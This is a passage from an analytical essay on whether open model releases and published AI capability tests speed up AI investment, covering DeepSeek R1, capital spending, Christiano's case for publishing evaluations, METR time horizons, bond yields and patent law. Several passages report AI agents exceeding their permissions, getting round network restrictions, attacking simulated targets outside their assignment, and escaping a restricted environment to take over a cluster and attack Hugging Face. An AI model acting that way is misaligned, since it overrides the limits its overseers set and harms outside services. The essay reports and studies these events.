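Investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting on the first row. The last row is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited it as the sell-off began. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related argument about training that week. He said that developers spend the savings from efficiency on making a more intelligent model because such a model is so valuable.

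Later events favoured the second reading. Taboga reports that weekly use of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. He calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but to show that, one would need to know how much of the growth came from lower prices. Use would have grown without R1, because models were improving, companies were finding new uses for them, and OpenRouter was a young company gaining customers.

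### Plans made before R1 and after it

The table gives capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, by the four American technology companies that spend the most on AI. The figures include spending on warehouses and offices as well as data centres. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figures are sums of its quarterly spending in each calendar year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Plan for 2025, and date announced | 2025 |
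|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | About 100 (6 February 2025) | 131 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 80 for AI data centres, year to June (3 January 2025) | 118 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 75 (4 February 2025) | 91 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 60–65 (24 January 2025) | 72 |
| Total | 154 | 251 | | 412 |

Spending rose 63 percent in 2024 and 64 percent in 2025, so R1 had no visible effect on the trend. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the Financial Times put the four companies' planned spending for that year at about $725 billion, up 77 percent. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

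Microsoft announced its spending plan before R1's release. Meta announced its $60 billion budget four days after the release, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, on 21 January. Both came too soon after R1 to have been planned in response to it. Alphabet and Amazon announced their plans after the market fall, and Alphabet's $75 billion was well above the less than $60 billion that analysts had expected. Alphabet may have been responding to R1, but it is just as likely that the analysts had misjudged a budget that was already settled. The clearest changes of plan came later in 2025. When Alphabet raised its figure to $85 billion in July, it cited demand from cloud customers.

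Executives said R1 gave them no reason to cut spending. On 29 January Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it was too early to know what R1 meant for infrastructure, but that heavy spending would still give Meta an advantage, and that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. In February Andy Jassy of Amazon argued that cheaper AI would raise total spending, as cheaper computing had. Both had just committed tens of billions of dollars and were unlikely to tell shareholders that it was a mistake, but they were right about their own companies. The day after the fall, an analyst in Morningstar's *AI stock rout* also correctly doubted that the large buyers would pause, since demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

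In China, Alibaba made the best-known announcement. On 24 February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. That is about 32 billion yuan a quarter, roughly what it had spent in the last quarter of 2024, when its spending rose some 80 percent from the quarter before. Alibaba was largely promising to keep up a pace it had reached before R1, so the size of the promise is weak evidence of a response to DeepSeek. In September 2025 it said it would go beyond the 380 billion.

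Just after R1's release, Reuters reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set aside more than 150 billion yuan for capital expenditure in 2025. ByteDance must also have made that decision before the release.

The evidence is better that R1 affected what Chinese companies bought. In late February Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their orders for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, because so many customers wanted to use DeepSeek's models. But in March Tencent's executives said DeepSeek had shown they could train models without adding chips as fast as they had expected. R1 may therefore have reduced the number of chips Tencent needed for training while increasing the number it needed to serve customers.

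OpenAI's reaction looks more like racing. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called R1 impressive on 27 January and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's release of o3-mini on 31 January as a response to R1, but this is doubtful because Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini would come out in a couple of weeks. After R1, he said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August OpenAI released the weights of two models. One open release may have led to another, which would spread knowledge further without any change in budgets.

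### How fast others copied the method

Within days of the paper, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reported reproducing R1-Zero's basic behaviour in a small model that played a number game, for about $30. In February another team that included Berkeley members released DeepScaleR, a small model that did slightly better than an early version of o1 on contest mathematics. Training it took 3,800 hours of chip time and cost about $4,500, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The team started from one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so it relied on DeepSeek's weights as well as its method.

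MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, spent more on M1, a full-sized reasoning model it released in June 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the cost of M1's reinforcement learning at $530,000, for three weeks on 512 chips. That is more than DeepSeek spent on the same stage, but MiniMax released M1 five months after the DeepSeek-R1 paper, whereas Meta took 23 months to produce its weaker copy of GPT-3.

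This is good evidence that R1 raised the quality of investment for universities and smaller companies, though not all of them needed it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, published its own reasoning model and a paper on training it by reinforcement learning in the same week as DeepSeek. Alibaba had released a preview of a reasoning model in November, and Google had done so in December. Developers like these already had o1 as a demonstration, so R1 probably saved them a few months at most.

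OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had also trained on its models' answers. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on this, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. If such copying works well, selling access to a model discloses part of what its developer knows, even when the developer publishes nothing. Taboga doubts that it works well on long tasks, because the copy learns from situations the original model reached and has no guidance once it makes a mistake of its own.

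### Does giving a model away discourage investment?

A laboratory has less to earn from building its next model if rivals can download one as good as its current model. How much less depends partly on how long closed models stay ahead of open ones. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The leading Chinese models are nearly all open. The two figures cover different models and periods, so they don't show that the gap is growing. Both suggest that a closed laboratory has, on average, less than a year to charge for its lead before an open model catches up.

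Companies can still profit from what they release. *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (Emery, Lim and Ye, 2024) uses share prices to estimate what listed American companies gain from publishing software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The average project was worth $842,000 to its owner, and all the projects together were worth nearly $25 billion. Projects were generally worth less if the licence let others do as they liked with the code, and companies facing more competition tended to gain less. DeepSeek used such a licence in a very competitive market, so it probably gained less from R1 than the average would suggest. The average is also a poor guide to flagship models, because companies can choose to publish the software they lose least by sharing.

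Start-ups seem to benefit too. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) finds that those active on GitHub were more likely to be acquired or go public, especially if they also held patents. Like Bostrom's mining company, they did best when they owned something others could not copy.

Other companies that sell models may bear the losses. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with a promise to release the weights, shares in two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1 and 17.1 percent in two days. Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses, lost 0.7 and 1.3 percent. Taboga interprets the falls as a reaction to the arrival of another credible supplier. Other news was also moving markets, and a closed model of the same quality and price might have caused similar losses.

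There are a few signs that some developers gave up competing with DeepSeek. By March 2025, 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, was building products on DeepSeek's models instead. But its founder had said in early January, before R1's release, that it would stop training the largest models, so R1 at most confirmed the decision. DeepSeek itself was funded by a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gave only a temporary advantage.

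Customers also kept paying for closed models. According to research that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers handled only 23 percent of the traffic, but their volume was nearly 40 times what it had been in January 2025. Open release may therefore have reduced the revenue per unit of AI work without yet reducing what the largest companies are willing to spend. A laboratory that sells only models has more to lose from this than Amazon or Alphabet, which rent out computers that can run any developer's models.

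### A better test

A convincing study of R1 would start with budgets instead of share prices. The most useful records would show what each company had approved for chips and data centres by 19 January 2025, and what it changed over the following year. Outsiders rarely see these records, but analysts publish capital expenditure forecasts for each large company. A researcher could compare forecasts from mid-January and mid-February, before and after each company's announcement, to separate revisions that followed R1 from those that followed new guidance.

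The study would also need a comparison group. Every company could download R1 on the same day, so the groups would have to differ in how useful R1 was to them. OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models and presumably learned little about the method, while many smaller laboratories had none. Comparing the change in spending between these two groups (a difference-in-differences design) would give some evidence of an effect. The researcher could test the quality of investment the same way, by measuring how much computing power each group needed to reach a given score before and after the paper.

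Even then, it would be hard to tell which part of the release mattered. DeepSeek disclosed V3's training cost in December, then R1's method, weights and low price together in January. Comparing R1 with Kimi K3 helps a little, because Moonshot also promised open weights but offered a much smaller discount. By Taboga's figures, K3 cost roughly half as much per token as OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas DeepSeek had charged less than a twentieth of the price of o1. Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6 percent after K3, which suggests that the claim of cheap training and use frightened investors more in January 2025 than the open weights did.

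## Published tests of what AI systems can do, 2023–2026

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. A published evaluation is a simpler case than DeepSeek's release, because competitors learn a score but get no weights, code or training method.

Many people who run these tests do so because they worry about dangerous AI, and since 2023 they have argued about whether publishing the results reduces or increases the danger. The best-known group is METR, a California non-profit that tests how much work AI systems can do on their own. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran. In July 2023, at the team's request, he wrote down his case for letting it publish more.

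### Christiano's case for publishing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano wants evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and what they have learned about the models' strengths and weaknesses. He is mainly concerned with agents, which are language models with added software that lets them act, for example by running commands or browsing the web. He would even publish small improvements to an agent's design if evaluators can't easily separate them from the results.

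He thinks underestimating AI is dangerous. A laboratory that underestimates its own model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are unlikely to act until they believe dangerous abilities exist. He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

The drawback is faster progress, though he expects the speedup to be small. He argues that insiders learn little from published scores and that a later slowdown offsets part of any acceleration. He also argues that the keenest developers already spend so much that they run short of chips and trained researchers, and that each further billion dollars yields less progress than the last. Policy (both laws and laboratories' own rules) seems to him to depend more on clear evidence and consensus than spending does.

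He also expects the effect to come more from the amount of investment than from its quality. Language models had improved mainly because developers made them larger and more efficient, which they could do without knowing in detail what the models were bad at.

He concludes that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the costs, but he calls this figure a "wild guess", and it isn't based on measurements. If he has overstated the benefits fivefold, they would about equal the costs at the lower end of his range.

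If test results mostly inform outsiders, they inform investors who have not yet put money into AI as well as officials who might regulate it, which weakens the point about insiders. Christiano's point about diminishing returns partly answers this objection, since new investors would be competing for the same scarce chips and researchers. But it doesn't help much where the new money goes to a part of the field that is still short of funding.

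### A day now and half a day later

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the claim that early progress leaves less to gain later. Suppose extra investment speeds AI up by one day now and slows it by *r* days later, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a day of preparation later is worth *v* days now, the net cost in present days is

cost = 1 − *r* × *v*.

Christiano's guess of half a day makes *r* 0.5, and he puts *v* at about 2, so the net loss is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. He argues that a later day is worth more because researchers can then study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones, and governments will be paying more attention. The table covers his range for *r*, from 0 to 0.9, and adds a negative value for the case where early progress brings more progress later.

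| Days returned later (*r*) | Net cost if a later day is worth 2 | Net cost if a later day is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 (a gain) | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

So his range runs from losing a full day to gaining most of one. The fact that later time is worth more helps his case only if some time is regained. If momentum compounds instead, the same factor of 2 increases the damage.

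Christiano rejects the momentum view, saying that both theory and the previous ten years of AI point the other way and that he hasn't seen anyone make the case for it. A simple case is that early spending can produce a product that earns money, which pays for more spending. Early spending can also lead chipmakers to build factories sooner and students to choose the field.

His 0.5 also applies to a special case, agents in 2023, when companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he worried, only millions on agents. A small later investment in agents could then cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, and improving them early would spread the jump out. For AI as a whole he puts the average *r* at 0, because if everything speeds up by a day, advanced AI arrives a day sooner. He puts software and spending specific to machine learning above 0, and improvements in the quantity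 and quality of computing hardware well below it. A test that persuades investors to pay for better agents may therefore bring advanced AI only slightly closer, while one that persuades them to pay for new chip factories could bring it more than a day closer for each day of progress gained now.

AI systems will probably do much of the research later. Christiano thinks this makes a later day both more valuable and harder to get back, and that the two effects cancel. For instance, if *v* doubled to 4 and *r* halved to 0.25, the loss would still be 0.

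By 2023 he thought further acceleration of AI in general was harmful on balance, though less harmful than many of his colleagues thought. He also thinks the world would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and worse computers, because scaling up from there would have been slow and expensive.

### What the first evaluators held back

ARC Evals published its first large report at the start of August 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four agents 12 tasks to find out how close they were to being able to acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. The tasks ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, and the agents completed only the easiest. The team described the tasks and the agents' results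 but left out the transcripts, the details of how it had built the agents, and any close discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Christiano said he hoped the team would eventually be much more liberal about what it published.

ARC Evals had a specific reason for caution. Auto-GPT, a popular free program from the spring of 2023, had a language model pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing its own next step. According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, the program's creator said he was inspired by a description of ARC Evals' tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation. This is an unusually direct link between a published test and a new program. But the description probably made little difference. ARC Evals thought a similar program would have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building such agents, came out earlier and independently.

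The original report withheld the design of its agents, but by 1 September an outsider had written a similar agent and described the results in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*. The December version of the original report includes the prompts that set up the agents. If the omissions slowed anyone down, the delay was weeks or months.

Laboratories now let evaluators test models before release, so evaluators have to keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model's abilities, when the tests take place or which company made it, and that they refer to the model by a codename. METR eventually publishes much of its own methods and tasks. Belfield (2025) recounts in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*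 that sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, except where this would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and to share more with trusted bodies such as their governments. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of reporting for tests of biological knowledge, since a public result might draw attention to a way of misusing AI.

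These arrangements weaken the case for full publication. If the main benefit of a test is that governments respond to it, a laboratory could show the result to officials without showing it to investors. But then nobody else can check the officials' judgement or the laboratory's.

### Tests as targets, and the Open Philanthropy survey

A published test also gives laboratories something to compete on. Researchers can use it to compare designs and training methods, which raises the quality of investment, and a high score is good advertising. Christiano's 2023 view that progress did not depend much on such information has become harder to defend. DeepSeek trained R1 on questions whose answers a program could check, and many tests are collections of such questions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls this kind of training a key driver of recent progress. Even if an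 evaluator keeps the questions private and publishes only the scores, developers can use a description of the test to work out what sort of practice material to make.

The opposite worry is that when results stay private, safety researchers can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. For example, IFP says outsiders still understand poorly how far this new kind of training can speed AI up. It recommends that companies publish general measurements of what their systems can do and how much computing power it took. Its argument, which resembles Christiano's, is that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of this already, so governments and scientists would learn more from publication than rivals would. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies may not know about.

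In 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to pay for more tests. It noted in its call for proposals that almost no existing tests measured progress towards extreme abilities, such as automating AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who was in charge, expected better tests to speed up AI but thought the benefits outweighed this. She also worried about the unilateralist's curse: if many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if most others rightly hold back.

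She therefore asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether the funding would be good or bad on balance. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports 30 answers, of which 11 were "positive", 14 "lean positive", 4 "no idea" and 1 "lean negative". When she asked for their first instinct, only 16 were positive and 11 felt torn.

Cotra's survey is good evidence that she was not acting against her colleagues' judgement. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 she asked would still have been in favour. But the survey provides almost no evidence about how much tests accelerate AI. Cotra did not ask about that, and she had already said in her invitation that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. The respondents were also specialists in AI risk, some of them at laboratories, rather than the investors whose reactions were in doubt. Cotra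 disclosed that she was married to one of the respondents, Christiano.

Two of the written answers are more informative than the totals. Oliver Habryka thought the value of the funding depended on how much new capability the grants paid for. He would oppose spending $5 million on training leading models in a large variety of games, but thought training runs under about $1 million were probably good on balance. Nate Soares had no idea whether the funding was good, because he doubted that tests would measure the real dangers or that anyone had a workable plan for responding to them. If Soares is right, the benefits are far smaller than Christiano supposes in his comparison, even if the downsides are also small.

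### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) measured how the yields on US government bonds moved around the release of new models. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. Governments don't sell AI, so a change in their bond yields suggests that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy.

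One study examined bond yields around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering the main models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall in yield from 4.3 to 4.2 percent raises the price by about 2 percent.

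Many other things move bond markets, so the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often changes as large occurred on those dates. They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 of the releases and later after 13. The table gives the probability of such a large change arising by chance, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

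| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The random-dates test assumes that laboratories do not time their releases in response to each other, which they may well do if they are racing. A second test drops that assumption but uses fewer releases, and its results are weaker. For all the releases it covers, the probabilities are 0.080 for the shorter period and 0.150 for the longer one. For those that brought forecasts forward, they are 0.030 and 0.120. The finding is fairly strong for the shorter period and doubtful for the longer one.

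What this means for investment is much less clear. A company that expects AI to pay off will want to borrow and build more, and that should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. But yields depend on saving as well as borrowing. Suppose that at a yield of 4 percent companies want to borrow 100 billion dollars and savers want to lend 100 billion. After a release, either of these could happen:

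- Companies want to borrow 110 billion at 4 percent and savers want to lend 120 billion. Yields fall to 3.9 percent, where both sides agree on 115 billion.
- Companies want to borrow only 90 billion at 4 percent and savers still want to lend 100 billion. Yields again fall to 3.9 percent, where both sides agree on 95 billion.

Yields fall by the same amount in both cases, but investment rises in the first and falls in the second. The first case resembles an explanation by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss. In his explanation, AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain, and their savings can sustain further investment in AI. Other explanations involve falling incomes for bond buyers or safer US government finances. The simplest model, in which everybody shares the same prospects, implies that each release lowered expected yearly consumption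 growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and leave the question open.

The share prices of Nvidia and of large American companies in general mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that the firms most exposed to AI gained, but only relative to the least exposed, so both results can be right.

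Lower yields might encourage investment directly by making borrowing cheaper, and company bond yields also fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward. But the savings are small. A company that borrows $10 billion at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves $10 million a year.

Bond yields are also weak evidence about the effect of publishing tests in particular, because a model release includes a product, a price and often a launch event. The fall in yields seems to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that outside experts with early access may have passed on what they knew. But METR received GPT-4.5 only seven days early, so its access couldn't explain a fall that began two weeks or more before the release. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Daniel Björkegren, building on the first version of their paper, which finds that yields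 fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open weights. Yields would be expected to rise if open models made more companies want to invest, but the rise could have other causes.

### What tests showed by 2026

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones the model can do. In simplified form, it then fits the curve

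*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off. A task as long as the horizon gives *P* = 0.5. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of tasks a quarter of that length and at 20 percent of tasks four times as long.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold a year) but every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year). METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent,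 and other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete with 80 percent success was doubling every 4.2 months. In September it reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. According to The Next Web, this version attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

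Laboratories also publish their own figures on how much AI research their systems do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February, but its own models made the ratings. The company made a more modest claim in its August risk report, where, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it said that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts the size of the gain.

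Figures showing that AI is speeding up AI research may worry regulators but also encourage investors to buy shares. A company raising money therefore gains from reporting high figures, even in a document about risk.

Outside review can correct some of this. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company's best tests of automated research had saturated. Its models do nearly all the tasks, so the tests can no longer tell better models apart. The company rated the risk as "low", with less confidence than before. Zvi Mowshowitz,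 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the document covers events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which he thinks is now a long delay. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two parts of the document, published on 20 October and 5 November.

### Did policy respond more than spending?

Christiano expected published information to affect policy more than investment. Investment did grow, with the four largest technology companies raising their capital expenditure by more than 60 percent in both 2024 and 2025. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Testing also attracted money, but far less. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

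Policy changed little until mid-2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in the following months, and Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a new model. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

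| Response | Date in 2026 | Most direct known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter on pacing AI research | July | Employees' own view that automated research is close |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses training and other tool-using work on its most capable models | By 25 September | Agents getting round network restrictions or probing government websites (accounts differ) |
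| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its permissions |
| Voluntary accord on controls and auditors | 29 September | No single known cause |

No published test clearly caused any of these responses. The employees who signed the letter could see their companies' work from the inside, and IFP points out that they gave no specific justification for their claims. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests that it could have run in secret. The UK institute's results on GPT-6 Astra came out the day before the accord, too late to have contributed much to it, though officials may have seen them earlier.

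The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, probably mattered more than any test score. In July, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a restricted environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services. The models were taking a security test at the time, according to METR's investigation.

Christiano expected information about capabilities to be an extremely important driver of policy unless there were major warnings, such as "an AI system taking over a datacenter". The events of 2026 are close to that exception, so they don't refute his prediction. They do suggest that governments and companies respond more readily to accidents than to measurements, since the three years of published tests before them had produced mostly voluntary commitments and a few state laws.

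Two bills in Congress offer some support for his view. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would make companies report internal models that show, unprompted, an ability to materially speed up AI research. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would require confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. Both bills depend on someone measuring what the models can do. At the time of IFP's report, neither had become law, but the new data centres were already under construction.

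### Faster progress and growing revenue

Measured progress has sped up since Christiano wrote, which might seem to count against his claim that early investment slows later progress. METR found a shorter doubling time, and Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

But his claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose progress ran at 10 units in 2023 and 20 in 2025, and that with less early investment it would have run at 8 and then 21. Early investment then added 2 units in 2023 and removed 1 in 2025, so *r* is 0.5, as he guessed, even though observed progress doubled.

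The speed-up is modest evidence against the timing of his prediction. He expected early spending to make further scaling harder, yet companies raised their spending rapidly for three years, and measured progress did not slow. The kind of training behind o1 and R1 also opened up a new set of easy improvements. Using up the easy improvements in one method slows the field less if researchers keep finding new methods.

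Other figures fit his view better. Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, and IFP reports that Epoch saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If companies spend over 60 percent more each year and the index keeps rising at the same rate, each point costs them more. That would suggest diminishing returns, although a point may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. The steady rate is also open to dispute, because Anthropic's own measurements show its recent Mythos models on a higher trend.

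Growing revenue makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was approaching $70 billion. Between March and September, the company's valuation rose by about 64 percent. Revenue alone could account for that increase, without any effect from published test results.

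Suppose a company invests $1.50 for every dollar of yearly revenue. If its revenue rises from $20 billion to $70 billion, its investment should rise from $30 billion to $105 billion. If it invests $115 billion instead, the extra $10 billion might be a response to published tests. But if the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7, the investment expected from revenue alone is between $91 billion and $119 billion, so the extra $10 billion could simply reflect error in the estimated ratio.

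Adjusting for revenue can also hide a real effect. Some customers may buy a model because it did well in a published test, and their payments then fund more investment. A study that compared companies with equal revenue would miss this part of the effect. But customers pay for models mainly because the models are useful, and they would learn much of this by trying them, even without published scores.

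METR's publication dates may offer a way to separate the effect of a published measurement from the effect of the model itself. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May. When a result is published, the model, its price and its customers stay the same, and only the public measurement changes. A researcher could collect these dates and check whether share prices or analysts' spending forecasts move more when METR's figure is further from what was expected. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

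## Patent publication, wartime secrecy and public brain research

In the AI cases, the laboratories chose what to disclose and when, so the effect of publishing is hard to separate from the effect of the underlying progress. A change in the law can separate the two. If a government makes hundreds of thousands of inventions public a year or two earlier, for reasons unrelated to any particular invention, researchers can compare inventions from before and after the change. Economists have studied several such changes in patent law, as well as one public programme that funded open science.

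A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build it, so publishing a patent is a method disclosure.

### Publishing American patents sooner

Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing, so rejected and withdrawn applications were never published. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, beginning with those filed on 29 November 2000. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that this brought publication forward by about 1.5 years. The more detailed figures here come from their 2022 working paper, which put the change at two years but reported the same main findings.

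The timing of the law had little to do with the state of any technology. The United States had agreed to the change in trade negotiations in 1994, to match other countries' rules, and opponents then delayed it for years. Hegde and colleagues recount in a column for CEPR, an economic research network, that these opponents included 26 Nobel laureates, who told the Senate that early publication would stifle the flow of new inventions. Congress let inventors opt out if they gave up foreign protection. Only 8.6 percent of successful applicants opted out between 2000 and 2003, so most inventors either feared publication less than the laureates did or valued foreign patents more than secrecy.

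A comparison of patents before and after November 2000 would also reflect the collapse of the dot-com boom. Hegde and colleagues therefore compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European Patent Office had always published applications after 18 months, so the law changed only the American publication date. The sample has 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003, with their European equivalents. Each pair describes one invention, so the quality of the idea can't explain a difference between the two patents, and any worldwide boom or bust affects both.

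| Outcome for American patents | Change after the law, relative to European twins |
|---|---|
| Citations by later patents, first 5 years after publication | 5.7% more |
| Citations by later patents, first 10 years | 14.7% more |
| Time from filing to the first 1, 3, 5 or 7 citations | 25–29% shorter |
| Overlap with a typical later patent in the same field | 12.0% more |
| Overlap with the closest later patents in the same field | 2.1% less |

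The delay is shorter partly because it is measured from filing and the law moved publication closer to that date, so the size of the cut is more informative. Before the law, the first citation came 30 to 33 months after filing, so a cut of 25 percent is about eight months. Publishing roughly 18 months sooner brought the next related invention forward by about half as much. Some of the later inventors presumably didn't need the American publication, because they already had the idea or had read the equivalent European one.

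Publication by a second office can matter even when a European twin is already public, because inventors seem to search mainly in their own country and language. When Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which the Japanese office publishes in Japanese, the law cut the time to the first citation by 37 percent, compared with 20 percent for European twins in the same type of calculation. The law had little effect on inventions filed under an international treaty that puts all applications in a single searchable collection. The main estimates thus measure the effect of a second publication, and going from complete secrecy to publication would probably have a larger effect.

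Citations are an imperfect sign that knowledge has spread, because patent examiners add many of them and may cite an old patent that the new inventor never read. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024), in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value*, criticise the American study for treating every citation as the result of an inventor's own search. It is somewhat reassuring that companies' citations of their own earlier patents, which they don't need a publication to learn about, showed no consistent rise after the law.

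### Why duplication can fall while spending rises

To measure overlap, Hegde and colleagues compared the technical codes that patent offices assign to each invention. The similarity of two patents is

*S* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

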